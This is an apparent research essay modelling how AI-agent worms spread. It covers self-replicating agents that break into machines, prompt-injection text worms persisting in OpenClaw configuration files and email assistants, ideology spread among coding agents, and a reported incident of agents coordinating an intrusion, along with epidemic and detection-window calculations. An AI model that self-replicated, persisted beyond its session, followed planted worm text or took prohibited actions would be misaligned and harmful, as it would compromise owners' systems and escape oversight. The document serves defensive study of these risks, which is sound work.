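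In the 2025 tests by Black and colleagues, models could already navigate a computing provider's website but struggled with the later steps. One of the harder tasks tested whether an agent could deploy copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy could then do the same. The Palisade chain shows that models have improved a great deal since then, but its agents ran on machines the researchers had rented, so they didn't have to earn the rent or keep an account open.

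Rented slots can also support a worm that breaks into computers. Their supply doesn't depend on how many machines the worm has captured, so they act as an outside pool and can sustain linear spread even when *R* is below 1. The Toronto-led worm needs at most 73 slot-hours per infection, which an A100 serving three requests at once would supply in about 24 hours. At $1–2 an hour for the A100, each infection would cost at most $24–48, and a budget of $1,000 a day would pay for at least 20 to 40 infections a day. The rate would stay there until the budget changed, the targets ran out, or the GPU rental company closed the account.

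## Worms that pass from agent to agent in messages

A text worm runs on its victims' own models, so it doesn't need to capture accelerators. Inference capacity doesn't limit its spread, because each infected agent already has enough to run its copy. The worm's speed depends instead on how often agents exchange material and how often they follow the worm's instructions.

Infecting an agent also takes far fewer model calls than the hundreds per target that Guan and colleagues reported. In the AgentWorm experiments described below, an infected agent had at most three conversations of eight turns each to infect another agent.

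### Morris II

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described the first worm of this kind, Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. Morris II relied on an "adversarial self-replicating prompt", an input that leads a model to repeat the input in its output and also do something harmful, such as leak personal data.

Cohen and colleagues' main target was an email assistant that answers messages automatically. The assistant stores old emails, and for each new email it retrieves the most relevant old ones and adds them to the model's prompt. An infected email sits in the store until the assistant retrieves it while answering someone else. If the model copies the infected email's text into its reply, and the recipient has a similar assistant that stores the reply, the worm has spread. They call this passive propagation, because nothing happens until another email arrives.

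The researchers tested the worm on an email assistant they had written, using 50 of one researcher's emails. Putting more emails in the prompt made the assistant more likely to retrieve the infected one, but made the model, Google's Gemini Pro, less likely to copy the worm's text. With 5 to 15 emails, the model always copied the text, but the assistant rarely retrieved the infected email, so the worm reached a new host once in every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30, it reached a new host once in every 2 to 5. With more than 30, the assistant usually retrieved the infected email, but the model often failed to copy the text, and the rate fell to about one in 10.

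A later version of the study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. It adds that this shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody had observed one on public email systems.

Suppose each assistant answers 20 emails a day, and one reply in five infects a new assistant. Each infected assistant then infects four others a day, so the number of infections initially doubles about every four hours. Generating replies ten times faster would barely change this, because the assistant spends most of the day waiting for mail. Real growth would be slower, since many emails come from people who don't use an assistant or whose assistant is already infected.

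### What the AgentWorm experiments measured

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a text worm on OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework. An OpenClaw agent loads its configuration files every time it starts and treats them as instructions from its owner. The worm's text gets the agent to copy it into one of those files, so it survives restarts. The agent then passes the text to other agents in shared chats.

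The team ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the attacker's command after a restart, and passed the text on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 82% when the text arrived in an add-on from a community marketplace, 55% when it came directly in a message, and 51% when it came from a linked web page.

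Repeated attempts raised these rates. Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, complied in 22% of trials on the first attempt and in 40% after up to three attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 hops, while those that relied on direct messages averaged 3.0. Each model has to write out the text again to pass it on in a direct message, and the instructions became vaguer and less authoritative along the chain.

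Compliance also depends on what the text asks for. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) spread ideologies through teams of six coding agents. A text promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and harmless causes such as whale welfare generally spread more easily. A brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections, whereas in the AgentWorm tests the most specific written rules only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. AgentWorm's text resembles routine setup instructions, which may be harder for a model to recognize as an attack than a message about an ideology.

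### The AgentWorm projection

Zhang and colleagues then estimated how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number active in April 2026. They based the estimate on a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model that used their measured success rates, not on an observed outbreak. In an SIS model, unlike in an SIR model, a cleaned host can be infected again. This suits a text worm, because deleting the text from an agent's files leaves its language model as vulnerable as before.

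If *N* is the number of agents and *I* the number infected, the model is

d*I*/d*t* = *β*_c · *I* · (1 − *I*/*N*) − *γ*_c · *I*,

where *β*_c is the infection rate and *γ*_c the removal rate. Infections stop rising when new ones exactly balance removals. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives

*I*\* = *N* · (1 − *γ*_c/*β*_c).

Time in the projection runs in cycles of interaction. Zhang and colleagues assume that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. With the 84% success rate measured for the model Minimax-M2.5, the calculation is as follows:

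- New infections per infected agent per cycle are *β* = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2.
- One infected agent therefore becomes 5.2 in a cycle, which corresponds to a continuous rate of *β*_c = ln 5.2 ≈ 1.65.
- Cleaning 5% per cycle corresponds to *γ*_c = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051.
- The equilibrium is *I*\* = 40,000 × (1 − 0.051/1.65), or about 38,800 agents, which is 97%.

The table separates the measured success rates from the equilibria that the model derives from them.

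| Model | Measured success rate | Projected share infected, 5% cleaned per cycle | Projected share infected, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 97% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 97% | 56% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 96% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 96% | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 95% | 37% |

If 5% of agents are cleaned each cycle, halving the worm's success rate hardly changes the result. The 97% figure comes mainly from the assumption that agents meet far more often than people clean them, and the experiments measured neither rate. If each agent contacted another only once in ten cycles, the infected share for Minimax-M2.5 would settle at 36%. At one contact in 20 cycles, the worm would die out.

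The length of a cycle matters for the same reason, but Zhang and colleagues don't specify it. In their model, the worm dies out if people clean more than 81% of infected agents per cycle, or 67% for Kimi-K2.5, although they conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. Cleaning that many agents would be nearly impossible if a cycle lasted a minute but quite achievable if it lasted a month.

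The projection also assumes that all 40,000 agents run the same model and are equally likely to meet. Agents in a chat group mostly meet the same few others, so a worm would soon run out of new agents to infect there. Zhang and colleagues expect real channels to slow it further, because other messages would distract the agents and people might notice strange requests. But their definition of success is stricter than spreading requires. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to carry out the attacker's command, but it still passed the text on in 55% of trials. In their tests, OpenClaw's sandbox, which keeps an agent from changing its real configuration files, stopped the worm completely, but none of the 82 public configuration files they examined had the sandbox switched on.

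### Thirty assistants that share documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Cambridge and other institutions, measured how a worm spread through a whole population of AI assistants in a small simulation. Each assistant had one user and a private memory. The assistants couldn't message one another, so the worm traveled in the documents their users exchanged. An assistant read an infected document, saved the attacker's goal to memory, and wrote it into a later document that another assistant read.

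The researchers first ran 36 populations of 3 to 12 assistants, each starting from one infected document. They then built three populations of 30 assistants, each with three infected documents, and ran each model once in each population.

| Model | Average share infected, 3–12 assistants | Share infected, 30 assistants | Chance of infection on reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 69% |
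| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 100% |

The last column comes from the smaller populations, where only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. For most models, then, the spread was limited more by whether clean assistants came across an infected document than by whether they complied with it.

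These results depend on a server run by the attacker. Infected assistants sent each new document to the server, which inserted a fresh copy of the worm's text. In a test without the server, on a different model, one infected document reached only 21% of assistants on average, mostly because assistants left the worm's text out of what they wrote.

A few assistants and documents did most of the spreading. In the populations of 30, just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps. Cleaning an assistant's memory doesn't remove the documents it has already written, which can reinfect it later. In the SIS model, by contrast, a cleaned agent stops spreading the worm at once.

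### Linear growth with computing power to spare

The number of infected assistants in the 30-assistant populations grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. A worm with a fixed pool of inference also grows linearly, but for a different reason.

The assistants had plenty of inference but few occasions to use it, since users gave them only about 190 tasks over 60 steps, or one per assistant every nine or ten steps. The infections an assistant caused typically came ten steps after its own.

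Infrequent exchanges slow growth, but they don't by themselves make it linear if *R* is above 1 and clean assistants are plentiful. *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates that assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, with an average of 1.66. At that average rate, an outbreak starting with three infected assistants would reach all 30 in the population in about three generations. Clean assistants soon became scarce, which slowed the spread before a long exponential phase could occur.

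The task schedule probably also made the curve straighter. Nearly every assistant that became infected did so during or shortly after its first task, so the curve partly reflects the order of those first tasks.

More inference speeds up linear growth when a worm has a fixed pool. The assistants' worm also grew linearly, but doubling the speed of their models would have changed almost nothing. It would have spread considerably faster if they had exchanged twice as many documents.

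In a larger population, only the worm with a fixed pool would keep growing linearly. If thousands of assistants exchanged documents at the same rate per assistant, an average of 1.66 new infections every ten steps would double the number infected about every 14 steps. This estimate is rough because it is based on about 100 early infections in 12 runs.

### Populations with several types of agent

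Real populations contain different AI models doing different jobs, so a single reproduction number can be misleading. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these differences in a model of how unsafe behavior could spread even without an attacker. In the model, one agent deviates from its task by accident, other agents read about its plan and adopt it, and some of them later correct themselves or get shut down. Even very rare deviations can start the process. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one deviation in a million independent decisions is 63%.

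For each pair of agent types, the model gives the average number of type-*b* agents that one type-*a* agent infects:

*K*_ba = (*λ*_ab / *γ*_a) · *q*_ab.

Here *λ*_ab is how often a type-*a* agent sends material to type-*b* agents, 1/*γ*_a is how long it stays infected, and *q*_ab is the chance that a recipient adopts the behavior. These numbers form a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is the factor by which infections grow per generation once the mix of types has settled. This eigenvalue replaces *R*, with the same threshold of 1. With one type of agent, it equals the number of contacts an agent makes while infected, times the chance of adoption.

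Suppose, as an illustration, that a population consists of email assistants and coding agents.

| Infected agent | Email assistants it infects | Coding agents it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 0.2 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Neither type could sustain an outbreak alone, because each infected agent infects on average only 0.2 others of its own type. Together they can, because the largest eigenvalue is 0.2 + √(2 × 0.5) = 1.2, which is above 1. If the coding agents stopped sending material to the email assistants, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.2 and the outbreak would die out, even though each infected email assistant would still infect two coding agents.

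Wu and colleagues measured only one part of this model, the effect of a single handoff. They gave agents 20 tasks, each with a prohibited action available. On normal tasks, the four AI models in their main comparison took that action 0% to 5% of the time. When the agents inherited a work history in which another agent was about to take it, they took it 40% to 95% of the time. The histories came from a model modified to refuse less, so they may not resemble what agents send one another in practice. The experiment didn't test whether the recipients would pass the behavior on.

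The study found one way such material could travel unnoticed: in a widely used coding test setup, two containers meant for separate runs could exchange data over their default network. A 2026 incident prompted Wu and colleagues' work. In that incident, OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an intrusion at Hugging Face. Outside investigators counted about 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack, but the study doesn't establish how the agents found the board or whether they learned the behavior from one another.

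## How cheaper and faster inference shortens the time to respond

A slow worm gives people time to notice it and act. The detection window is the time from the first detectable sign of an outbreak until the outbreak exceeds a stated size, such as the most machines a company could clean without shutting down its network. Within that window, people have to notice the sign, work out what it means and isolate machines.

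More efficient inference shortens the time to respond. How much depends on whether the worm has too few inference slots for its copies or already has as many as they can use.

### How the window scales

If the first sign appears when the worm has *n*₀ hosts, the stated size is *M* hosts and growth is exponential, then

window = ln(*M*/*n*₀) / *r*.

When the supply of inference limits growth, 1/*r* is the payback time, *W*/(*s*·*g*). The window is then the payback time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. For growth from 10 hosts to 1,000, the multiplier is ln 100, or about 4.6. With the Toronto-led worm's illustrative payback time of 140 hours, the window is 27 days.

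A worm with a fixed pool of *C* slots grows linearly, so its window is (*M* − *n*₀) · *W*/*C*. With ten slots and a *W* of 73 slot-hours, it takes about 300 days to grow from 10 hosts to 1,000. Both windows are proportional to *W*, so halving *W* halves them.

When growth is exponential, raising *M* adds relatively little time to respond. A company that could tolerate 10,000 infected machines instead of 1,000 would gain only 13 days.

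If every agent has a slot whenever it needs one, *r* is roughly *p*/*τ* and the window is ln(*M*/*n*₀) · *τ*/*p*. With the Palisade figures (45 minutes per attempt, one success in three), the window is about ten and a half hours. Faster inference shortens only part of each attempt, so it helps this kind of worm less.

### The limit on speed-ups

Let *f* be the share of attempt time that goes to inference, and let inference become *e* times faster. Everything else takes as long as before, so the new attempt time is

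*τ*′ = *τ*(1 − *f* + *f*/*e*).

With *f* = 0.8 and *e* = 10, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so tenfold faster inference makes attempts only about 3.6 times faster. Faster inference alone can never make attempts more than five times faster, because the other 20% of the attempt would remain even if inference took no time (Amdahl's law).

| Inference share *f* | Attempts with inference 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Upper limit |
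|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1.3× faster | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |

The first row is the earlier illustration of a 45-minute replication, in which the model ran for 19 minutes. Tenfold faster inference would cut that attempt to 28 minutes and the doubling time from 1.6 hours to about one hour. The last row is a guess for a worm that usually copies only its harness and makes hundreds of model calls per target, as the Toronto-led worm did. Nobody has published a measurement of *f* for either case.

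The formula covers only faster inference. A smaller model also takes less time to copy, and a higher success rate means fewer attempts, which saves all the time the extra attempts would have taken, including waiting time.

*W* has no such limit because it counts only the time a slot is busy, so making inference ten times faster cuts *W* to a tenth. A worm that is short of slots gets the full benefit until its agents' own pace becomes the limit.

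### Why a fixed response time becomes dangerous

Suppose people need a fixed time *D* to contain an outbreak after they notice it. During that time, the outbreak grows by a factor of e^(*rD*), where *r* is its growth rate. Doubling *r* squares this factor, so tenfold growth becomes hundredfold. To keep the outbreak to the same size, people would have to contain it in half the time.

The table applies this to the Toronto-led illustration, assuming that the supply of inference is the limit and that containment takes three days.

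| Fall in *W* | Payback time | Doubling time | Window from 10 to 1,000 hosts | Growth in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 hours | 4 days | 27 days | 1.7-fold |
| 2× | 70 hours | 2 days | 13 days | 2.8-fold |
| 10× | 14 hours | 10 hours | 2.7 days | 170-fold |
| 100× | 1.4 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours | Targets run out |

At today's illustrative rate, a three-day response is good enough because the worm does not double in that time. If *W* fell tenfold, ten infected machines would become 1,700 in the same three days. To hold growth to 1.7-fold, defenders would have to contain the worm in about seven hours, even on weekends.

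Growth in the last row is too fast if the fall in *W* comes entirely from faster inference, because the agents' own pace would then limit growth. If inference takes 95% of attempt time, agents with unlimited slots would have a doubling time of about three hours after a hundredfold speed-up, rather than one. In the tenfold row, the supply of slots is still the limit, so the figures don't change. If inference takes 80% of attempt time, the agents' pace would become the limit after a speed-up of less than fourfold.

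A worm that finds few GPUs is slow now, but it has the most room to speed up as inference becomes more efficient. In the earlier case with GPUs on 1% of machines, the payback time was 88 days. A hundredfold speed-up would cut it to 21 hours. With an inference share of 95%, the worm would still be short of slots, so further speed-ups would still help.

### Four sources of improvement

Faster chips, cheaper serving, smaller models of equal ability, and fewer or better attempts can all shorten the payback time, but they affect different parts of it.

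#### Faster chips

*W* falls when an accelerator generates tokens faster. Price-performance, the usual statistic for hardware progress, is a poor guide to this speed. It measures calculations per dollar, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts its improvement at about 1.3 times a year. An agent's speed depends more on how fast the chip can fetch the model's weights from memory. A per-dollar measure also fits a worm poorly, because it does not pay for the hardware it steals.

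*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied this measure to chip sales and found that total capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The ratio suggests that inference capacity per unit of arithmetic capacity rose about 1.8-fold. Most of the 4.6-fold growth came from more arithmetic capacity, and the total doesn't show how much faster any single request ran.

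A worm benefits from new chips only if it can capture them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady and owners retire few chips, about 60% of existing capacity is less than a year old. Old hardware would therefore not hold a worm back for long if it could reach a typical mix of AI chips. But the newest chips may well be in the best-guarded data centers, so a worm might find mostly older ones.

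#### Cheaper serving

Better software and larger memories let one accelerator serve more requests at once, which raises *s*, the number of slots. If each request still runs as fast as before, doubling *s* shortens the payback time as much as halving *W* does.

Serving costs depend on hardware, software and the model, so published figures rarely separate their effects. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributed the fall to economic forces and to more efficient hardware and algorithms.

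#### Smaller models of equal ability

A smaller model can shorten the payback time in three ways at once. Each token takes less time to generate, so *W* falls. The model leaves more memory free for other requests, so *s* rises. It also fits on more machines, which raises *g*. For example, a model that generates tokens four times as fast and fits on twice as many of the infected hosts cuts the payback time to one-eighth, even if *s* stays the same.

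Data collected by Epoch AI include a clear example. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of its R1 reasoning model with 33 billion parameters. In May it released one with 8 billion that did about equally well:

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B, January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% | 41 |
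| R1-0528 Qwen3 8B, May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% | 74% | 42 |

The size fell fourfold in four months. But these scores are from exam-style questions, and equal scores don't guarantee equal skill at long tasks such as breaking into a machine.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming GPU costing under $2,500 matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. Air and colleagues point out that the two smaller models that replicated in their experiments are within the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI uses for such a GPU. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, and in May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of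 four months since January.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency over a longer period. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 benchmarks, and fitted

capability = *k* · ln(training computation) + *b*.

Here *k* is how much a model gains from more computation, and *b* rises as training methods improve. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* differed between the three families of models they used to measure it.

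The sixfold rate is also for training, not inference. If developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a sixfold saving in training corresponds roughly to a model 2.4 times smaller. The true figure for small models could be higher, because Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output. Both DeepSeek models in the table are distilled.

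A smaller model isn't always faster to run. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model in the Palisade experiments, uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The smaller model is quicker to copy and fits on one GPU, but it needs more computation per token.

#### Fewer or better attempts

*W* also falls when an agent fails less often or needs fewer calls to succeed. In the Palisade test, the average number of attempts per working copy fell from 18 with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 1.2 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

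Small open-weight models improved too. Air and colleagues tested two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models, from successive generations, in the same harness. The older model took full control of the target in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%. Only the newer model produced a working copy.

Gains of this kind are limited on any particular target because *p* can't exceed 1. Improving from Opus 4.6's success rate to perfect reliability on that test would reduce the number of attempts by only a fifth. The open-weight models have more room to improve, since the best one needs three attempts per copy and the Toronto-led worm needs about the same number.

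#### How soon a tenfold gain could arrive

The published rates differ so much that they imply very different timetables.

| Measure | Source | Improvement per year | Time to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar of hardware | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.3× | 9 years |
| Agent inference per unit of chip arithmetic | Calculated from Li | 1.8× | 4 years |
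| Training computation for equal capability | Ho and colleagues | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 15 months |
| Price of an equal benchmark score | *The Price of Progress* | 5× to 10× | 12 to 17 months |

Multiplying these rates together would count some gains twice, because the price in the last row already reflects better hardware and algorithms. If the payback time fell by a factor of 1.8 each year, 140 hours would become 78 hours after one year and 43 after two. If it fell by a factor of six each year, it would be 23 hours after one year and 4 after two. The forecast depends heavily on this rate, which nobody has measured for a worm.

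### Why a falling price says little about elapsed time

Price is the most widely reported measure of progress in inference. Epoch AI has estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices at a given level of performance are dropping faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Attempts are not necessarily getting shorter at the same rate.

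Providers can lower the price of a token by making each user wait longer for it. As Tom's Hardware explains in an article on the InferenceMax benchmark, a GPU produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once. Suppose a server can generate 100 tokens a second for a single agent, or 20 a second for each of 50 agents. The second arrangement produces ten times as many tokens per hour, so each token costs a tenth as much, but each agent runs at a fifth of the speed.

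This helps a worm that is short of slots. Serving 50 agents at once multiplies *s* by 50 and *W* by 5, so such a worm recovers the inference it used in a tenth of the time. A worm with more slots than copies would spread more slowly, because each attempt would take longer. It would do better to run fewer requests on each GPU, at a higher cost per token.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to computation. A provider can cut its profit margin, find cheaper electricity or buy chips at a discount, and none of this changes how fast a captured GPU runs. Prices can stay high even while efficiency improves. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, which would push prices up.

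A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens an agent needs. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it writes three times as many before each action, an attempt becomes more expensive and may also take longer. A price per completed task, like the one in *The Price of Progress*, accounts for this but doesn't measure time. For a worm, the useful measurements would be the hours per attempt and the slot-hours per working copy on a fixed set of machines, repeated with each new generation of models and hardware.

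### How long detection takes now

Air and colleagues compare their 30- to 60-minute replications with a median enterprise detection time of 10 days. The 10-day figure comes from the 2024 edition of *M-Trends*, an annual report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In the latest edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before detection) was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

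Mandiant attributes the increase largely to more cases of espionage and of North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities. The median for both categories was 122 days. The increase doesn't mean that defenders have become worse at noticing ordinary attacks. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

Over 14 days, the Toronto-led worm in the illustration would grow about 11-fold, or about 120-fold if *W* halved. A worm with the Palisade growth rate would run out of targets well before the 14 days were over. The Toronto-led worm would also run out of targets if it stayed hidden for 122 days, because even its present growth rate would be enough to multiply it about a billionfold in that time. A low growth rate protects people only if somebody notices the worm within a few payback times.

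But a median for single intrusions is not the right number to apply to a whole outbreak. A worm on many machines has many chances to be noticed. Suppose that each infected host has the same chance of being noticed each day, independently of the others, and that the median for one host is 14 days. Half of all outbreaks will then come to light by the time their infected hosts have accumulated 14 host-days in total. If the outbreak grows smoothly from one host at a daily rate *r*, it has accumulated (e^(*rt*) − 1)/*r* host-days by day *t*. Setting this equal to 14 gives a size at first detection of

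e^(*rt*) = 1 + 14*r*.

The next table uses this formula and the growth rates from the earlier table, and again allows three days for containment.

| Fall in *W* | Median time to first detection | Infected hosts then | Infected hosts three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 days | 3 | 6 |
| 2× | 5 days | 6 | 16 |
| 10× | 1.9 days | 25 | 4,300 |
| 100× | 8 hours | 240 | Targets run out |

A faster worm is detected sooner because it infects more machines that could reveal it, which partly offsets its speed. A tenfold increase in *r* makes the outbreak only about seven times larger when someone first notices it. The outbreak then grows from 25 hosts to 4,300 during containment. Dwell time ends at detection, so it excludes the containment period.

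The calculation is optimistic because machines in the same company usually share monitoring, so a worm that goes unnoticed on one may go unnoticed on the others. Mandiant reports that some intruders stay hidden by using network devices that can't run the usual security software. Staff who see a single alert may also mistake an outbreak for a minor infection.

It may be too pessimistic in another way. Mandiant's figures come from targeted attacks, in which the intruder often tries to stay quiet. A worm that scans the network, copies large files and keeps GPUs busy would be easier to spot, at least on networks where such activity is unusual. Network operators began filtering Slammer within an hour. But 14% of the victims in Mandiant's cases learned of the intrusion from the attackers, and victims of a worm that demands no ransom would get no such notice.

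Attackers have already shortened the time defenders have to respond in other situations, without much help from AI. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and passing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is mainly because the first group installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher also estimates that attackers now exploit new flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, so even immediate patching would often come too late.

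### Whether attackers would spend the gains on harder targets

An attacker could use efficiency gains to attack better-defended machines rather than to make a worm faster, which would leave *W* and the detection window about the same. Commercial users have often made a similar choice, spending a good part of their savings on harder problems. *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent improvement on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models.

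Harder targets can cost much more to attack than the machines infected by the Toronto-led worm, where each infection would cost at most $24–48 on rented hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an Epoch AI experiment, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, by working backward from patches that had not yet reached users. A worm that spent $1,000 on inference for every machine would spread very slowly.

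However, the worm could build an exploit for a popular browser once and share it among its copies, because the same exploit works on many machines. Divided among 1,000 infections, the cost would be $1 each. After that, the worm would behave like a classic worm with a fixed exploit until people installed the patch. The Toronto-led worm sped up in a similar way after it found the password file.

Even without sharing, a worm can use more efficient inference both to spread faster and to take on harder targets. Suppose a network has 1,000 easy machines, each taking 73 slot-hours to infect, and 9,000 hard ones, each taking 730. With the Toronto-led values for *s* and *g*, the payback time is 140 hours for easy machines and 58 days for hard ones. If inference becomes ten times more efficient, these fall to 14 hours and 140 hours. The worm then goes through the easy machines ten times faster, and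 afterward spreads through the hard ones as fast as it used to spread through the easy ones.

This assumes that the agent can recognize the easy machines and attack them first. In the Toronto-led runs, agents could not do this reliably and wasted many attempts on the hardest machines. More capable agents might waste even more inference on such machines if they tried longer before giving up.

The objection is strongest when easy targets are gone. If defenders fix the simple weaknesses as quickly as models become more efficient, *W* stays the same and so does the window. Estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of the pace required. They estimate that better training methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year to a model trained with a fixed amount of computation. By their conversion, this roughly triples the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by how long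 they take people. If the same rate applied to break-ins, and a worm's model can now find weaknesses that take a skilled person an hour to find, defenders would have to remove those that take up to three hours within a year, and up to nine hours within two. The estimate covers general benchmarks rather than hacking, and its range of 0.1 to 0.5 units corresponds to task length growing by a factor of 1.4 to 6 a year.

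## Where the spread stops

Four separate factors can limit the spread of a worm that uses an AI model to break into computers. Some machines have no flaw the model can exploit, some are on networks the worm can't reach, some take too much reasoning to break into, and there may be too few accelerators to run the model. Cheaper inference eases at most the last two limits.

| Ceiling | What sets it | Effect of cheaper inference |
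|---|---|---|
| No usable flaw | Patches, configuration, newly published flaws | None, if the model is no more skilled |
| Not reachable | Network layout, firewalls, logins | None |
| Too much reasoning | Attempts needed and inference per attempt | Raises it |
| Too few accelerators | Hardware in the infected machines | Raises it only if the model fits on more machines |

The number of exploitable machines changes as researchers publish new flaws. Real attackers targeted one of the 2026 flaws in the Toronto-led network within ten hours of its disclosure, according to a report that Guan and colleagues cite. Reach can also change suddenly, because an infected machine may open a route to another network or hold a password that works elsewhere.

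A shortage of accelerators limits how many hosts can be infected by a worm that installs its whole model on each one. Air and colleagues tested a worm of this kind on targets that all had GPUs. In the Toronto-led design, a shortage only slows the worm unless people are also cleaning hosts.

### Random targeting and shared target lists

A worm that picks targets at random wastes more effort as it spreads, as the factor 1 − *i* in the SI equation shows.

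Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm whose copies avoided repeating one another's scans, and found that it kept up a high infection rate for much longer than a randomly scanning worm would. *Inside the Permutation-Scanning Worms* (Manna, Chen and Ranka, 2010) models such worms mathematically. Each copy scans its own stretch of addresses, moves elsewhere when it finds a host that is already infected, and stops after a set number of these encounters. Copies still repeat some scans, because one can move to a stretch that another has already covered.

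The Toronto-led agents wasted even less, because besides reserving targets, they gave new copies a list of the remaining ones and skipped machines that already had the worm. With a fixed supply of inference and equally hard targets, such a worm infects machines at a constant rate until its list runs out. A worm that attacks at random and can't recognize infected machines slows from the start. By the time the first worm has infected every machine, the second has infected only 1 − 1/e of them, or about 63%.

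The Toronto-led runs ended at a similar figure, with copies on 62% of machines. But those agents skipped infected machines, so repeated attacks can't be the reason they didn't spread to the rest.

For a reasoning agent, recognizing an infected machine matters more than sharing a list. An agent picking at random from 33 machines needs about 135 picks, on average, to choose every machine at least once, so about 102 picks are repeats. If it takes a minute to notice each repeat, it loses less than two hours in total, but if it makes a full attempt each time, it does about four times as much work.

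### Unequal difficulty

A shared list doesn't help with machines that are hard to break into. Suppose each attempt on host *j* succeeds with probability *p*_j, independently of earlier attempts. The host then takes 1/*p*_j attempts on average, and the chance that it falls within *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*_j)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical network of 33 hosts, each attempt by the worm succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5 on 20 hosts and *p* = 0.05 on the other 13. On average, the worm needs 20/0.5 = 40 attempts to compromise all the easy hosts and 13/0.05 = 260 for the hard ones, or 300 in total. If every host had the average success probability, about 0.32, the worm would need about 102 attempts.

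The next table shows the expected progress if the worm makes one attempt on every remaining host, then goes around again.

| Rounds | Attempts so far | Easy hosts infected (of 20) | Hard hosts infected (of 13) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 10 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 2 | 55 | 15 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 3 | 72 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 5 | 98 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 22 |
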